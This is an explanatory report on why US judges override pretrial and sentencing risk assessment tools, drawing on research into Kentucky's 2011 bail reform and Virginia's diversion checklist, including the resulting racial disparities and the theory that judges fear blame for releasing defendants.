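# Why judges override pretrial risk assessment tools, and the unequal blame for releasing and detaining

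## What does a pretrial risk assessment tool tell a judge, and what may the judge do with it?

After police arrest someone in the United States, a court usually decides within a day or two whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The wait can last months, and the defendant has not yet been convicted. The decision is largely a prediction of whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested for a new offence before trial, both of which are known as pretrial misconduct. Many courts now give the judge a statistical estimate of this risk from a pretrial risk assessment tool, a scoring method that is often just a checklist of points. The estimate commonly comes with a recommendation to release or detain.

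The tool's recommendation seldom binds the judge, and a decision that differs from it is called an override. One common explanation for overrides is that a judge may expect far more blame for releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime than for jailing someone who would have done no harm.

### From arrest to release or jail

Bail decisions may be made by a judge, magistrate, clerk magistrate, hearing officer, county judge or justice of the peace, according to Smith (2026) in *Requiring Written Bail Determinations*, though "judge" is the usual shorthand for them all. Research that Smith cites puts a typical bail hearing at one to five minutes. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, a federal court found in 2017 that up to 45 arrestees at a time went through video hearings of a minute or two each, in front of a hearing officer and a prosecutor and almost never with a lawyer of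 their own. State law required the officers to weigh the circumstances of the offence and the defendant's ability to pay, but in practice they mostly used a schedule that sets a bail amount for each offence. In 2015 they went below the schedule in 7.2 percent of cases and above it in 10.7 percent.

Hearings in Illinois looked similar until recently. In *Some Observations*, Stemen and Griffin report that hearings in four counties in 2022 ran four to six minutes, and that judges gave no reason for 49 to 88 percent of their decisions, depending on the county. When judges in Cook County (Chicago) gave a reason, they most often mentioned the defendant's risk scores and whether the defendant was on probation or parole. The state abolished money bail in September 2023, and hearings at which the prosecutor seeks detention have since become much longer, with medians of 10 to 30 minutes.

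Kentucky, where researchers have studied overrides most closely, holds no hearing at this first stage. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) describes the routine in the early 2010s. An officer of the state's pretrial services agency interviewed the defendant in jail, calculated the risk score, and phoned a judge within 24 hours of booking. The judge decided within a few minutes. The defendant was not on the line, and no prosecutor had yet reviewed the charge. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, also listened to eight sample calls from 2019, in which the judge heard the defendant's name and age, the risk information, the charges, and a description of the incident that quoted the police report.

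Kentucky still uses the telephone call. According to *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview*, a presentation by the agency's head (Darcy, 2026), the judge now also receives the police citation, the defendant's criminal history, and a report with the risk scores and a recommendation.

The judge has roughly four options:

- Release on recognizance, where the defendant goes home on a promise to return.
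- Supervised release, which adds conditions such as reporting to an officer or keeping away from the alleged victim.
- Money bail, a sum that someone must pay or guarantee before the jail lets the defendant out.
- Detention until trial.

In most states, a defendant who cannot afford bail can pay a bail bond agent a nonrefundable fee, typically 10 percent of the bail, to guarantee the full sum to the court. Kentucky is one of four states that ban this business.

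### From facts to a recommendation

According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), designers build such a tool by using the records of past defendants to estimate how strongly each fact about a person (age, criminal history, employment and so on) correlates with the outcome they want to predict. They turn those correlations into points, which add up to a risk score. Cut-offs divide the range of scores into risk levels, usually low, moderate and high, and a legislature or court system may attach a recommended action to each level.

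From March 2011 to the middle of 2013, Kentucky used a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. The state's pretrial agency had built it by fitting a regression, a standard statistical method, to Kentucky court records.

In a hypothetical case, police arrest a warehouse worker for shoplifting, a misdemeanor (a less serious offence than a felony). He has lived in town for three years, but to confirm this, the officer must use the defendant's phone to reach five people who will vouch for his address, and only two answer. The officer does verify his job. The defendant is awaiting trial in an earlier trespassing case, once missed a court date in a misdemeanor case, and has one old misdemeanor conviction.

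| Question | Yes | No | This defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified local address, and a year or more in the area? | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Verified means of support? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Current charge a Class A, B or C felony? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New charge while another case is pending? | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or an earlier missed date in a felony or misdemeanor case? | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Earlier missed date in a criminal traffic case? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
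| Prior misdemeanor conviction? | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Prior felony conviction? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior conviction for a violent crime? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse? | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape? | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **13** |

Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, so his score of 13 put him at the top of the moderate band. More than half of his points came from the pending case, an accusation no court has yet decided. If he had been out of work, with nobody to support him, he would have scored 14 and the officer would have described him to the judge as high risk.

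The judge heard only the defendant's risk level, not the score, so defendants with 6 points and 13 points were both described as "moderate". Albright points out that the levels also rank people without giving odds. The judge knew that a moderate-risk defendant was more likely to commit misconduct than a low-risk one, but not whether the chance was one in ten or one in three.

The arithmetic does not determine how a judge should treat a defendant who scores 13. In June 2011 a Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for high-risk cases. The shoplifter therefore came with a recommendation to release. The cut-off of 14 was a policy choice, and a large departure from existing practice. Some 90 percent of cases fell below it, while judges had until then granted release without money bail in only 32 percent. Albright calculates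 that to preserve existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below about 4. A cut-off of 2 would have meant recommending release less often than judges already granted it. All three policies are compatible with the same checklist and the same predictions, but under two of them the shoplifter gets no recommendation to release. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which is critical of these tools, makes the same point about the labels in *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, arguing that "low" and "high" reflect how much risk a jurisdiction will accept, which the data cannot determine.

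So a judge who overrides the tool may disagree with its forecast for this particular defendant, or may accept the forecast but think that the legislature set the threshold in the wrong place.

### The Public Safety Assessment

Kentucky replaced its own checklist in July 2013 with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy, had developed from about 750,000 cases. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an organisation that helps courts adopt the tool, explains the scoring in *How the PSA Works*. The PSA uses nine factors: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, and six items about past convictions, missed court dates and incarceration. None of them concerns a job, an address or drug use. The defendant gets separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of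 a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest.

The PSA contains no recommendation, so each jurisdiction has to write its own in a grid that matches combinations of scores to conditions of release. APPR calls this grid a Release Conditions Matrix. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*, which compared a number of local grids, found that they differed in structure and in the options they offered, and that they gave more weight to the current charge than to the risk assessment. Two people with identical scores can therefore get different recommendations because they live in different counties or because one faces a more serious charge.

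Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide. APPR's *Implementing the PSA* also lists 148 counties and cities in 24 other states, including Los Angeles, Chicago's Cook County and Houston's Harris County, with the latest additions in 2026. Like the old Kentucky checklist and most other pretrial tools, the PSA is simple enough to score by hand. Albright contrasts these tools with COMPAS, a much-debated tool with hundreds of inputs, and classes it as black-box machine learning. Most of the research on judges' overrides is about how people respond to short published checklists, which limits how far it applies to more opaque systems.

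### What counts as an override

In nearly every jurisdiction the tool is advisory. The Montana Office of Court Administrator (2024), for instance, tells its courts that the judge decides, whatever the PSA score or the state's guidelines indicate. Kentucky's 2011 law required judges to give a reason for departing from a recommendation, but a couple of words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk," were enough. Since 2017, however, Darcy explains, Kentucky's pretrial officers have had to release low- and moderate-risk defendants charged with nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanors without calling a judge. The cases that still reach a Kentucky judge are therefore more serious on average than they were in 2011.

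A harsh override is a decision to detain, or to set money bail, when the tool recommended release. A lenient override is a decision to release when the tool recommended detention. The policy determines which kinds can occur. Under Kentucky's 2011 law, judges received no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so lenient overrides were impossible. Every Kentucky override from those years was therefore harsh, and that alone is not evidence of which way the judges lean.

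Money bail is the hardest to fit into these definitions, because whether it leads to release or detention depends on whether the defendant can pay. In Philadelphia, according to research that Smith cites, 40 percent of defendants with bail of $500 stayed in jail. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes the case of Keith White, who faced drug, gun and traffic charges in Fayette County, Kentucky. In August 2018 a judge set his bail at $7,500, which he could not pay, and he spent the next 83 days in jail. Smith also cites a study of Harris County by Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, which found that detention made misdemeanor defendants 25 percent more likely to plead guilty, for reasons unrelated to guilt.

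Counting money bail as harsh, as Albright does, reflects what the judge ordered but overstates how many people end up in jail. Counting only the people who stay in jail mixes the judge's decision with the defendant's ability to pay. The two measures can change quite differently after a reform, so it matters which one a study reports. Illinois has largely removed the ambiguity by abolishing money bail. *Bond Court Observations*, an earlier report on the state's courts, describes this as leaving judges with essentially two possible decisions. Federal policy now opposes abolishing money bail, and an executive order of August 2025 called for suspending or ending federal funds to places that have adopted "cashless bail".

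### How judges keep their jobs

State and local judges make almost all of the decisions described here, and their tenure is less secure than that of federal judges, who serve for life. The Brennan Center's *Judicial Selection* (2015) found that 21 states chose trial judges in nonpartisan elections, 11 in partisan elections, 20 through appointment by the governor, and two through the legislature. (Some states mix methods, so the figures overlap.) In all but three states, judges of the main trial courts must at some point win another election or reappointment. Stevenson and Doleac note that Kentucky's circuit judges, who try felonies, run in nonpartisan elections every eight years, and that Virginia's legislature appoints its circuit judges for terms of the same length. The first bail decision in Kentucky usually belongs to a district judge, who sits on a lower court and is also elected. Magistrates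 and hearing officers hold office under separate rules and may not feel the same electoral pressure.

Lawsuits pose little threat to judges. In *Mireles v. Waco* (1991), a lawyer claimed that a judge had authorised police officers to use excessive force in bringing him to the courtroom. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the judge was immune from the suit itself as well as from paying damages. The only exceptions are for acts that are not judicial in nature and acts wholly outside the court's jurisdiction. Courts have applied the rule to newer complaints too. In August 2026, according to the legal site FindLaw, a federal court dismissed a suit against a Nevada judge whom a litigant accused of using AI to decide his motions. Immunity does occasionally fail. *Federal court says municipal judges don't have immunity in bail bonds case* (Ehrlick, 2025) describes a bail bond company's suit against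 two municipal judges in Bozeman, Montana, which a federal judge allowed to proceed. The state's judicial standards commission, which handles complaints about judges' conduct, had dismissed a similar complaint against the same two judges.

Immunity ordinarily protects a judge from paying damages for either mistake, whether to the victim of a released defendant or to a defendant jailed for no good reason. If judges still fear one mistake more than the other, the difference has to come from voters, the governors and legislators who control reappointment, press coverage, or disciplinary bodies like Montana's.

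## What did Kentucky judges do when the law told them to release?

Kentucky judges mostly kept setting money bail. The 2011 law made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but Stevenson and Doleac calculate that the median judge granted it to only 37 percent of them. The share of defendants released before trial by any means rose by four percentage points, but within a couple of years it had fallen below its starting level.

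### House Bill 463

The legislature passed the law, House Bill 463, in February 2011. Its supporters wanted to reduce Kentucky's jail and prison population, which had grown for a decade and strained the state budget. The bill required judges to consider the risk assessment in bail decisions, and it attached a recommendation to the result.

Under *Pretrial release and bail options*, a section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, the court "shall order" the release of a defendant who poses a low risk of fleeing, missing trial or endangering others. Defendants can be released on recognizance or on an unsecured bond, which is a promise to pay a sum if they miss a court date, with nothing due in advance. The same rule applies to moderate-risk defendants, although a later version of the statutes adds that the court must consider GPS monitoring for them.

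But the duty to release depends on the defendant's risk, which the judge decides after considering the score. Kentucky's general rule on release, *Release on personal recognizance or unsecured bail bond*, makes a similar exception for anyone whom the court, in its discretion, finds to be a flight risk or a danger to others. So a judge who said "flight risk" to the pretrial officer on the phone was overriding the tool, but was arguably also making a finding that the statute allowed.

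The Intercept (2020) reported that Kentucky had no oversight of how judges used the scores and no penalty for ignoring them. For certain drug charges, another section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes requires a court that refuses release to document its reasons, but the grounds for refusal are again flight risk and danger.

A case in The Intercept shows how little it took for a judge to require bail. In 2018, police in Hardin County arrested Demontez Campbell, then 29, for third-degree burglary after what he describes as a domestic dispute at his own house. He had a record of nonviolent theft and drug charges, and the tool rated him a moderate risk. The authorities considered him a flight risk because he came from Louisville, an hour's drive away. The judge set bail at $15,000. Campbell, who worked at a Subway restaurant, could not pay, spent six months in jail and then pleaded guilty in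 return for probation. The statute at the time made release the default at moderate risk, and the Public Safety Assessment, which Kentucky had been using since 2013, does not count addresses. These rules conflict with the article's account, which attributes the bail to the moderate rating and the rating partly to his address. The concern about Louisville more likely came from the people handling the case than from the score.

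Accounts differ on how much of the 2011 law was new to judges. Molyneaux (2024) writes in *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* that many judges had chosen not to use the tool while it was optional. Albright tested this by comparing how judges treated defendants just below and just above the line between low and moderate risk. Someone with 5 points differs very little from someone with 6, so if judges treated the two groups differently, they were probably paying attention to the label. By comparing the size of that difference before and after the law, Albright estimates that judges were already using the risk levels in about 80 percent of cases. If that is right, the requirement to look at the assessment changed fairly little, and the law's main change was the default.

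### A small rise, then a fall

The first thorough study of the law was *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) by Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor then at George Mason University. Using records of more than a million Kentucky criminal cases, Stevenson tracked outcomes month by month and looked for an abrupt change when the law took effect, a method called an interrupted time series.

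If judges had fully complied, they would have released every low- and moderate-risk defendant. According to Stevenson and Doleac, that would have raised the release rate for this group by 37 percentage points, from 63 percent to 100. The rate rose only to 67 percent, so the reform produced about a ninth of the additional releases it could have.

The use of money bail changed much more. According to The Intercept's account of the study, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. The two results are consistent because many people had already been getting out by paying bail.

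Rough arithmetic gives the size of this group. Before the law, about 63 of every 100 defendants got out, around 32 of them without money bail, so 31 paid. After the law, about 67 got out, 45 of them without money bail, so 22 paid. On these numbers, nine of the 13 people newly spared money bail would have left jail anyway, and four would have stayed. The split is approximate because the release rates cover low- and moderate-risk defendants while the money bail figures cover everyone, and because the calculation assumes that judges did not raise bail for others at the same time.

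The nine still benefited, because Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds and they would otherwise have had to find the money themselves or through family and friends. But their releases did little for a legislature that wanted emptier jails. A plausible reason is that judges applied the default most readily to the defendants who worried them least, whose bail they would previously have set low enough to pay.

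By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial effect had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. The total release rate did worse, falling below its level before the reform.

If more people were still being released without money bail than before the law, but fewer were being released overall, then the number released by paying bail must have fallen by more than the number released without it had risen. Judges may have set higher bail when they still required it, or the defendants who still faced bail may have been poorer or charged with more serious offences than those who had faced it earlier.

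The reason judges drifted back is less clear. Habit could explain it, as could a sense that following the default was safest while the law was new and in the news. The drift is evidence against the idea that judges had been holding people only because they lacked information about risk, since they kept receiving the risk levels with every call.

### Could something else explain the numbers?

An interrupted time series can't separate a policy's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time, and a lot changed in Kentucky in 2011. House Bill 463 had about 150 pages and 110 sections. One provision directed police to issue citations for many misdemeanors that had previously led to arrest. That would have kept some of the mildest cases out of jail and left judges with a more serious group, which could hide part of any new leniency. The checklist had also changed on March 18, less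 than three months before the law took effect. The points for a pending case rose from five to seven, and those for an earlier missed court date fell from four to two.

Albright dealt with both problems by starting the data on March 18, leaving out the offences that moved to citations, and using high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, as a comparison group. Across about 131,000 first bail decisions, the rate of release without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to the high-risk group. How much of this rise came from the recommendation itself is a separate question. Stevenson's 13-point increase falls within that range, so the initial jump seems well supported. Albright's data end in June 2013, so they cannot confirm the later decline.

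### The judge on the phone

Statewide averages hide large differences between judges. Stevenson and Doleac ranked Kentucky's judges by how often they granted low- and moderate-risk defendants release without money bail. Some did so more than 70 percent of the time, and others almost never did. The median judge did so 37 percent of the time, overriding the default in nearly two cases out of three. These overrides were always harsher than the default, since the law allowed no other kind.

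Judges work in different counties and see different defendants, which must account for some of the spread. But this cannot explain the low rates, because the default covered every low- and moderate-risk defendant. A judge who always followed it would have had a rate of 100 percent whatever the local mix of cases, and even the most compliant judges fell well short of that. The median judge's rate was not far above the 32 percent of all cases in which judges had granted such release before the law. When they overrode the default, many judges seem to have made the same decision they would have made in 2010 and added a reason.

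Many of the overrides probably involved people near the top of the moderate band, where the legislature had set its cut-off far above existing practice. But Albright also looked separately at misdemeanor defendants with a score of zero, which meant they had no pending case, no missed court dates and no convictions. Before the law, judges released 66 percent of them without money bail. The law raised that share by 14 or 15 percentage points, which implies that about one in five still had to post money. These judges can hardly have been reacting to the defendant's record. They might have been reacting to the description of the incident, which the checklist leaves out, or following a local custom of setting some bail for certain charges.

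### Black and white defendants with the same score

Albright's first paper on Kentucky, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that judges did not override the default equally often for everyone. According to Molyneaux's summary, they were more likely to override it for Black moderate-risk defendants than for white ones. This disparity appeared only after House Bill 463.

Stevenson suggested in The Intercept that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants but saw it as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. A study by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, described by Molyneaux, offers some support for the general idea. Judges from around the country sentenced a hypothetical defendant. Without a risk score, they were less likely to incarcerate the defendant if he was poor, but with a score they were more likely to. That experiment concerned sentencing and wealth, however,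 and Kentucky's records allow a more direct test.

In a 2024 draft of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright later measured the gap more fully. Part of it came from the checklist, on which Black defendants scored 6.4 points on average and white defendants 5.3, mainly because more Black defendants had missed court dates or had earlier convictions for felonies or violent crimes. If judges had always followed the recommendation, and had set money bail for everyone at high risk, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points more likely than white defendants to get money bail. In practice they were 9.3 points more likely. The other six points came from what judges did with the recommendation.

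Before the law, judges released low- and moderate-risk Black and white defendants without money bail at similar rates. The law raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 for Black defendants. This gap appeared even between people with identical scores, but only below the cut-off of 14. Among high-risk defendants, there was no consistent racial gap before or after the law.

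This could happen in two ways. A judge might apply the default to a white defendant but override it for a Black defendant with the same score. Or each judge might treat Black and white defendants alike, but judges who work where few defendants are Black might follow the default more often.

A made-up example illustrates the second possibility. One county has 950 white defendants and 50 Black defendants, and another has 600 and 400. Both start by releasing 30 percent of defendants without money bail. After the law, the first county's judges raise that share to 50 percent and the second county's to 35 percent, with no distinction by race in either county. Across the two counties, 44 percent of white defendants now avoid money bail, but only 37 percent of Black defendants do.

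Kentucky's geography makes this plausible. In more than half of its counties, fewer than 5 percent of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30 percent are. When Albright allowed responses to the law to differ by judge, the racial difference in its effect, originally about eight points, shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Allowing responses to differ by county gave similar results. In 2018, Stevenson had similarly found that no change in racial disparities remained after she allowed each circuit court its own trend.

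Most of the new gap, then, came from differences between judges. Some judges may still have read the label differently depending on the defendant's race, since the remaining gap of about two points is consistent with either none of this behaviour or a modest amount. The 2019 finding concerned moderate risk, where judges have more room to interpret. The 2024 test pools all scores from 0 to 13, which could dilute a difference confined to that band.

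Among the 114 judges who made nearly all of the decisions in this part of the data, those whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher tended to respond about four points less to the default, against an average response of 15 points. This relationship did not shrink much when Albright accounted for the judges' race, sex and experience, whether they had faced an opponent in the 2010 election, how often the people they released had missed court or been rearrested, and county crime rates. But it lost statistical significance once Albright accounted for whether the county was rural. Judges in Louisville and Lexington may have resisted the default for reasons related to cities and large court systems, which the data cannot cleanly separate from the race of the defendants. Albright's 2025 version of the paper concentrates on the effect of recommendations, and its introduction no longer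 lists race among the findings.

The distinction matters a good deal for the remedy, though it may be little comfort to a Black defendant in Louisville. If individual judges treat similar cases differently, training them or reviewing their decisions might help. If whole counties ignore the default, the state would have to get those counties to comply, and a fairer checklist would do little.

### Kentucky since 2013

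Kentucky replaced its old checklist with the better-researched Public Safety Assessment in July 2013. The Intercept reports that the change affected neither how many people were released nor the racial disparities. If judges were overriding most of the old checklist's recommendations, there was little reason to expect them to follow the same recommendations from a new tool.

The state also simplified the new tool's output. In a 2017 explanation of the rules, the law firm Adams Attorneys described a single scale from 2 to 12, with 2 to 5 meaning low risk, 6 to 9 moderate and 10 or more high. Adding the tool's two six-point scores, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, gives the same range. On such a scale, a person with 5 for missing court and 2 for a new arrest gets the same label as a person with 2 and 5. Molyneaux argues for keeping these risks apart, because someone who is likely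 to miss a hearing may not be dangerous. A text-message reminder might be enough for a defendant whose main risk is missing court, but it might do nothing for one whose main risk is a new arrest.

By 2016, more than half of the law's initial effect on Kentucky's release rate had gone. That year, 67 current and former district and state attorneys still described the state's programme as "very effective". But Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, a think tank, told The Intercept that judges often disregarded the assessment.

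*Disparate Justice*, a report from Spalding's organisation, the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, found that nearly 60 percent of cases in Kentucky were subject to money bail. The figure appears to come from after the change of tool, because the report refers to separate risks of missing court and of new criminal activity, as the Public Safety Assessment does. It leaves a little over 40 percent of cases without money bail, compared with 32 percent just before House Bill 463 and the 90 percent or so that full compliance would have meant in 2011. The comparison is loose, since the sources may count cases differently, but it suggests that the law had a small but lasting effect on bail. Statewide totals have also become a poorer guide to what judges do because of the state's automatic releases, the subject of Albright's *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (2025).

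Kentucky legislators have proposed both weakening and strengthening the presumption of release. One bill that The Intercept described in 2020 would have required detention for high-risk defendants and ended the duty to release those at low risk. It died in committee. More recent bills would strengthen the presumption. A 2024 bill in the Kentucky General Assembly would have removed the statute's loose language about flight and danger and based release on a defined risk level combined with the type of charge. One clause would have required judges to release on recognizance even some low-risk defendants facing serious felony charges, and allowed them to add only nonfinancial conditions. The next year's version, which the Kentucky General Assembly (2024) drafted that December, would have let a judge hold certain defendants until a detention hearing, on the judge's own initiative or at the prosecutor's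 request. A judge who wanted to keep such a person in jail would then have had to do so openly, rather than by setting bail the defendant could not pay.

A bill that the Kentucky General Assembly (2025) drafted in December 2025 for the 2026 session reused the wording of the 2024 bill. Kentucky bills put the existing law they would delete in brackets, and this bill's brackets still contain the old language about flight, appearance and danger. Fourteen years after House Bill 463, judges were therefore still working under essentially the same default and could depart from it in the same way.

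## What does the Virginia evidence show, given that most of it concerns sentencing?

Most of Virginia's figures concern sentencing, not bail, though they often appear beside Kentucky's as evidence that judges ignore risk scores. They come from the Nonviolent Risk Assessment, a checklist used to identify low-risk drug, larceny and fraud offenders and recommend them for diversion, a milder punishment than the jail or prison term they would otherwise face. A judge who uses it is sentencing someone already found guilty, and can properly consider what the person deserves as well as what he might do next.

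The sentencing evidence is mixed. Judges refused most recommendations for diversion, but were lenient toward young offenders whom the tool scored as risky. Virginia has a separate pretrial tool, which researchers have studied far less. In the one large set of figures on it, overrides lean heavily toward detention.

### A box on the cover sheet

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the legislature set a goal of diverting 25 percent of nonviolent offenders from prison, and a new sentencing commission had to find the least risky ones. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes the commission's risk checklist, which went statewide in July 2002. The commission used the records of 1,500 offenders to predict who would be convicted of another felony within three years. The checklist gave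 points for age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record, among other things. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison added only nine.

A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheets after conviction. If the score is below the cut-off, the box for "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" is ticked on the cover sheet the judge sees, just under the sentence range from the state's guidelines. For someone facing up to a year in jail, the alternative is probation or another sentence without custody. It can also be a shorter jail term if the offender faces prison, which in Virginia means more than a year.

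Judges must explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. But the ticked box only adds milder sentences to the permitted range and removes none, so a judge can ignore it and send a low-risk offender to prison without explaining why. Kentucky judges had to give a reason for overriding the tool, even if they only said "flight risk" over the phone.

### How often judges diverted low-risk offenders

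Stevenson and Doleac calculate that diversion among eligible offenders would have risen by up to 25 percent (apparently meaning percentage points) if judges had followed every recommendation. It actually fell from 34 percent to 33 percent. The median judge diverted about 40 percent of the people the tool recommended for diversion, with rates ranging from around 20 percent among the strictest judges to almost 70 percent among the most lenient.

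Garrett and Monahan (2018), in *Judging Risk*, found much the same in later records. Of 8,443 eligible offenders, 3,396 scored as low risk, and 1,433 of those (42 percent) received an alternative sentence. The alternative was typically time in a local jail instead of a state prison, so even a judge who followed the recommendation often kept the offender locked up.

The effect of full compliance depends a good deal on what "diversion" means. In the *Online Appendix* (2023) to the final version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac simulate full compliance in several ways. The incarceration rate would have been 19 percentage points lower if every low-risk offender had avoided custody, but only seven points lower if those facing prison had instead spent a year in jail.

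Judges did pay some attention to the box, even though the total stayed flat. In the 2019 version, Stevenson and Doleac compare offenders just below and just above the cut-off, as Albright did with Kentucky's risk levels. Those who got the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But judges seem to have treated an empty box as a warning, although it was meant to show only that there was no recommendation. Harsher sentences for the other offenders offset the leniency toward low-risk ones.

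This also helps reconcile the flat total with a newer study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16 percent for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. Those figures exclude offenders who scored above the cut-off.

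The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), finds no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration, although replacing low-risk prisoners with high-risk ones should have reduced crime. In the appendix, the estimated change in new felony convictions within three years is an increase of 0.8 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The tool was also a weak predictor. Given one offender who went on to commit a felony and one who did not, it scored the first as riskier about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A more elaborate model that the two economists built reached 59 percent.

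Judges also lost interest over time, diverting 45 to 50 percent of low-risk offenders in the early years but 35 to 40 percent by 2017, a drift much like Kentucky's.

Unlike Kentucky's default, the Virginia tool lets judges override it in both directions. In the 2019 version, judges refused 56 percent of the recommendations for diversion and diverted 16 percent of the offenders who had no such recommendation. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a law article that draws on the same research, gives 57 and 27 percent. If about 40 in every 100 offenders score as low risk, as in Garrett and Monahan's data, there would be roughly 22 harsh overrides and 10 to 16 lenient ones, so judges leaned toward harshness, but not overwhelmingly. They depart from the state's sentencing guidelines as a whole in about a fifth of cases, going above and below the range equally often.

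### Leniency toward the young

The clearest pattern in the overrides is leniency toward young defendants. Stevenson and Doleac find that judges were six or seven percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same risk score and guidelines sentence, whether or not the tool had recommended diversion. Estimates in the *Online Appendix* also imply that young defendants' sentences were about 23 percent shorter than those of older defendants with the same score and guidelines sentence who appeared before the same judge.

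Youth raises the risk score because young people reoffend more, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy, on the view that young people are impulsive and less to blame for what they do. A risk label can hide this conflict from a judge. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) describes a hypothetical judge who is told that a young woman is "high risk" but knows little about the scoring except that it is "evidence-based". That judge could easily hold her age against her without realising it.

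Virginia judges probably used their discretion to shield young defendants from most of the increase in incarceration that the tool implied. After the state adopted the tool, the chance of incarceration rose by four percentage points for defendants under 23 relative to older ones. Full compliance would have raised it by about 15 points.

This fits poorly with the theory that judges mainly fear being blamed for a new crime. A judge with that fear should be toughest on the people most likely to reoffend, and should welcome a score that identifies them. The overrides also don't appear to reflect better predictions by judges. Stevenson and Doleac checked whether judges departed from the score when an alternative prediction model disagreed with it, and found no sign that they did.

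A weaker form of the blame theory could still fit this result. The public may forgive leniency toward a 20-year-old shoplifter more readily than toward a 40-year-old one, and the tool covers only nonviolent offenders, whose next offence may not make the news. But mercy plainly explains some of what judges do with a risk score, so a theory of overrides that leaves it out does not fit the Virginia evidence.

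Judges showed Black defendants less of that leniency. Estimates in the appendix imply that Black defendants received sentences about 12 percent longer than other defendants with the same score, guidelines sentence and judge. This gap persists within each judge's cases, whereas most of the racial gap in responses to the default in Kentucky came from differences between judges. The Virginia comparison can't rule out differences that the worksheets don't record. Introducing the tool did not measurably change racial disparities across the state.

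### Too few treatment places?

Garrett and Monahan also surveyed the state's circuit judges. Most agreed that sentencing should take the risk of reoffending into account, but a sizable minority were uncomfortable with the tool, and one said, "I also don't go to psychics." Judges had received almost no training in the tool, and some did not fully realise it was available.

A strong majority of the judges also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to incarceration. Garrett and colleagues found that judges divert more low-risk offenders in places with more mental health and drug treatment. A judge may therefore accept that an offender is low risk, and have no fear of blame, but still send him to jail because no programme is available.

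Scarce treatment probably explains some of the differences between counties, but it can't easily explain all of the refusals. Stevenson and Doleac note that diversion rates were low even in many of Virginia's most populous counties and did not closely track population density. More than half of eligible offenders were facing prison, and for them a shorter jail term, which requires no treatment place, would have counted as diversion. Causation may also partly run the other way, since counties whose judges like alternatives have more reason to pay for them.

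Fear of blame might make Virginia's circuit judges harsher on average, but it does not explain why some divert 20 percent of low-risk offenders and others almost 70, unless local politics or press coverage varies just as widely. The legislature reappoints all of these judges, so the formal threat to their jobs is the same across the state.

Prosecutors, rather than judges, effectively make some of these decisions. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the prosecutor has negotiated, and Garrett and Monahan report that prosecutors often left risk scores out of the bargaining. Virginia's chief prosecutors are elected every four years, so any fear of blame that influenced a negotiated sentence may have been the prosecutor's.

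Many of the judges whom Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended. The best evidence in Virginia that such blame affects judges' decisions comes from a different checklist, for sex offenders, in use since 2001. Its only effect on the guidelines range is to raise the top for people with high scores. Yet after Virginia introduced it, defendants convicted of rape became five percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24 percent.

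Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges a second opinion to cite if things went wrong. The tool might instead have taught judges that these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, but, like Kentucky's risk levels, it doesn't give probabilities. Fear of blame is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it comes from a small group of cases and interviews with judges, with no direct measure of that fear.

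### Virginia's pretrial tool

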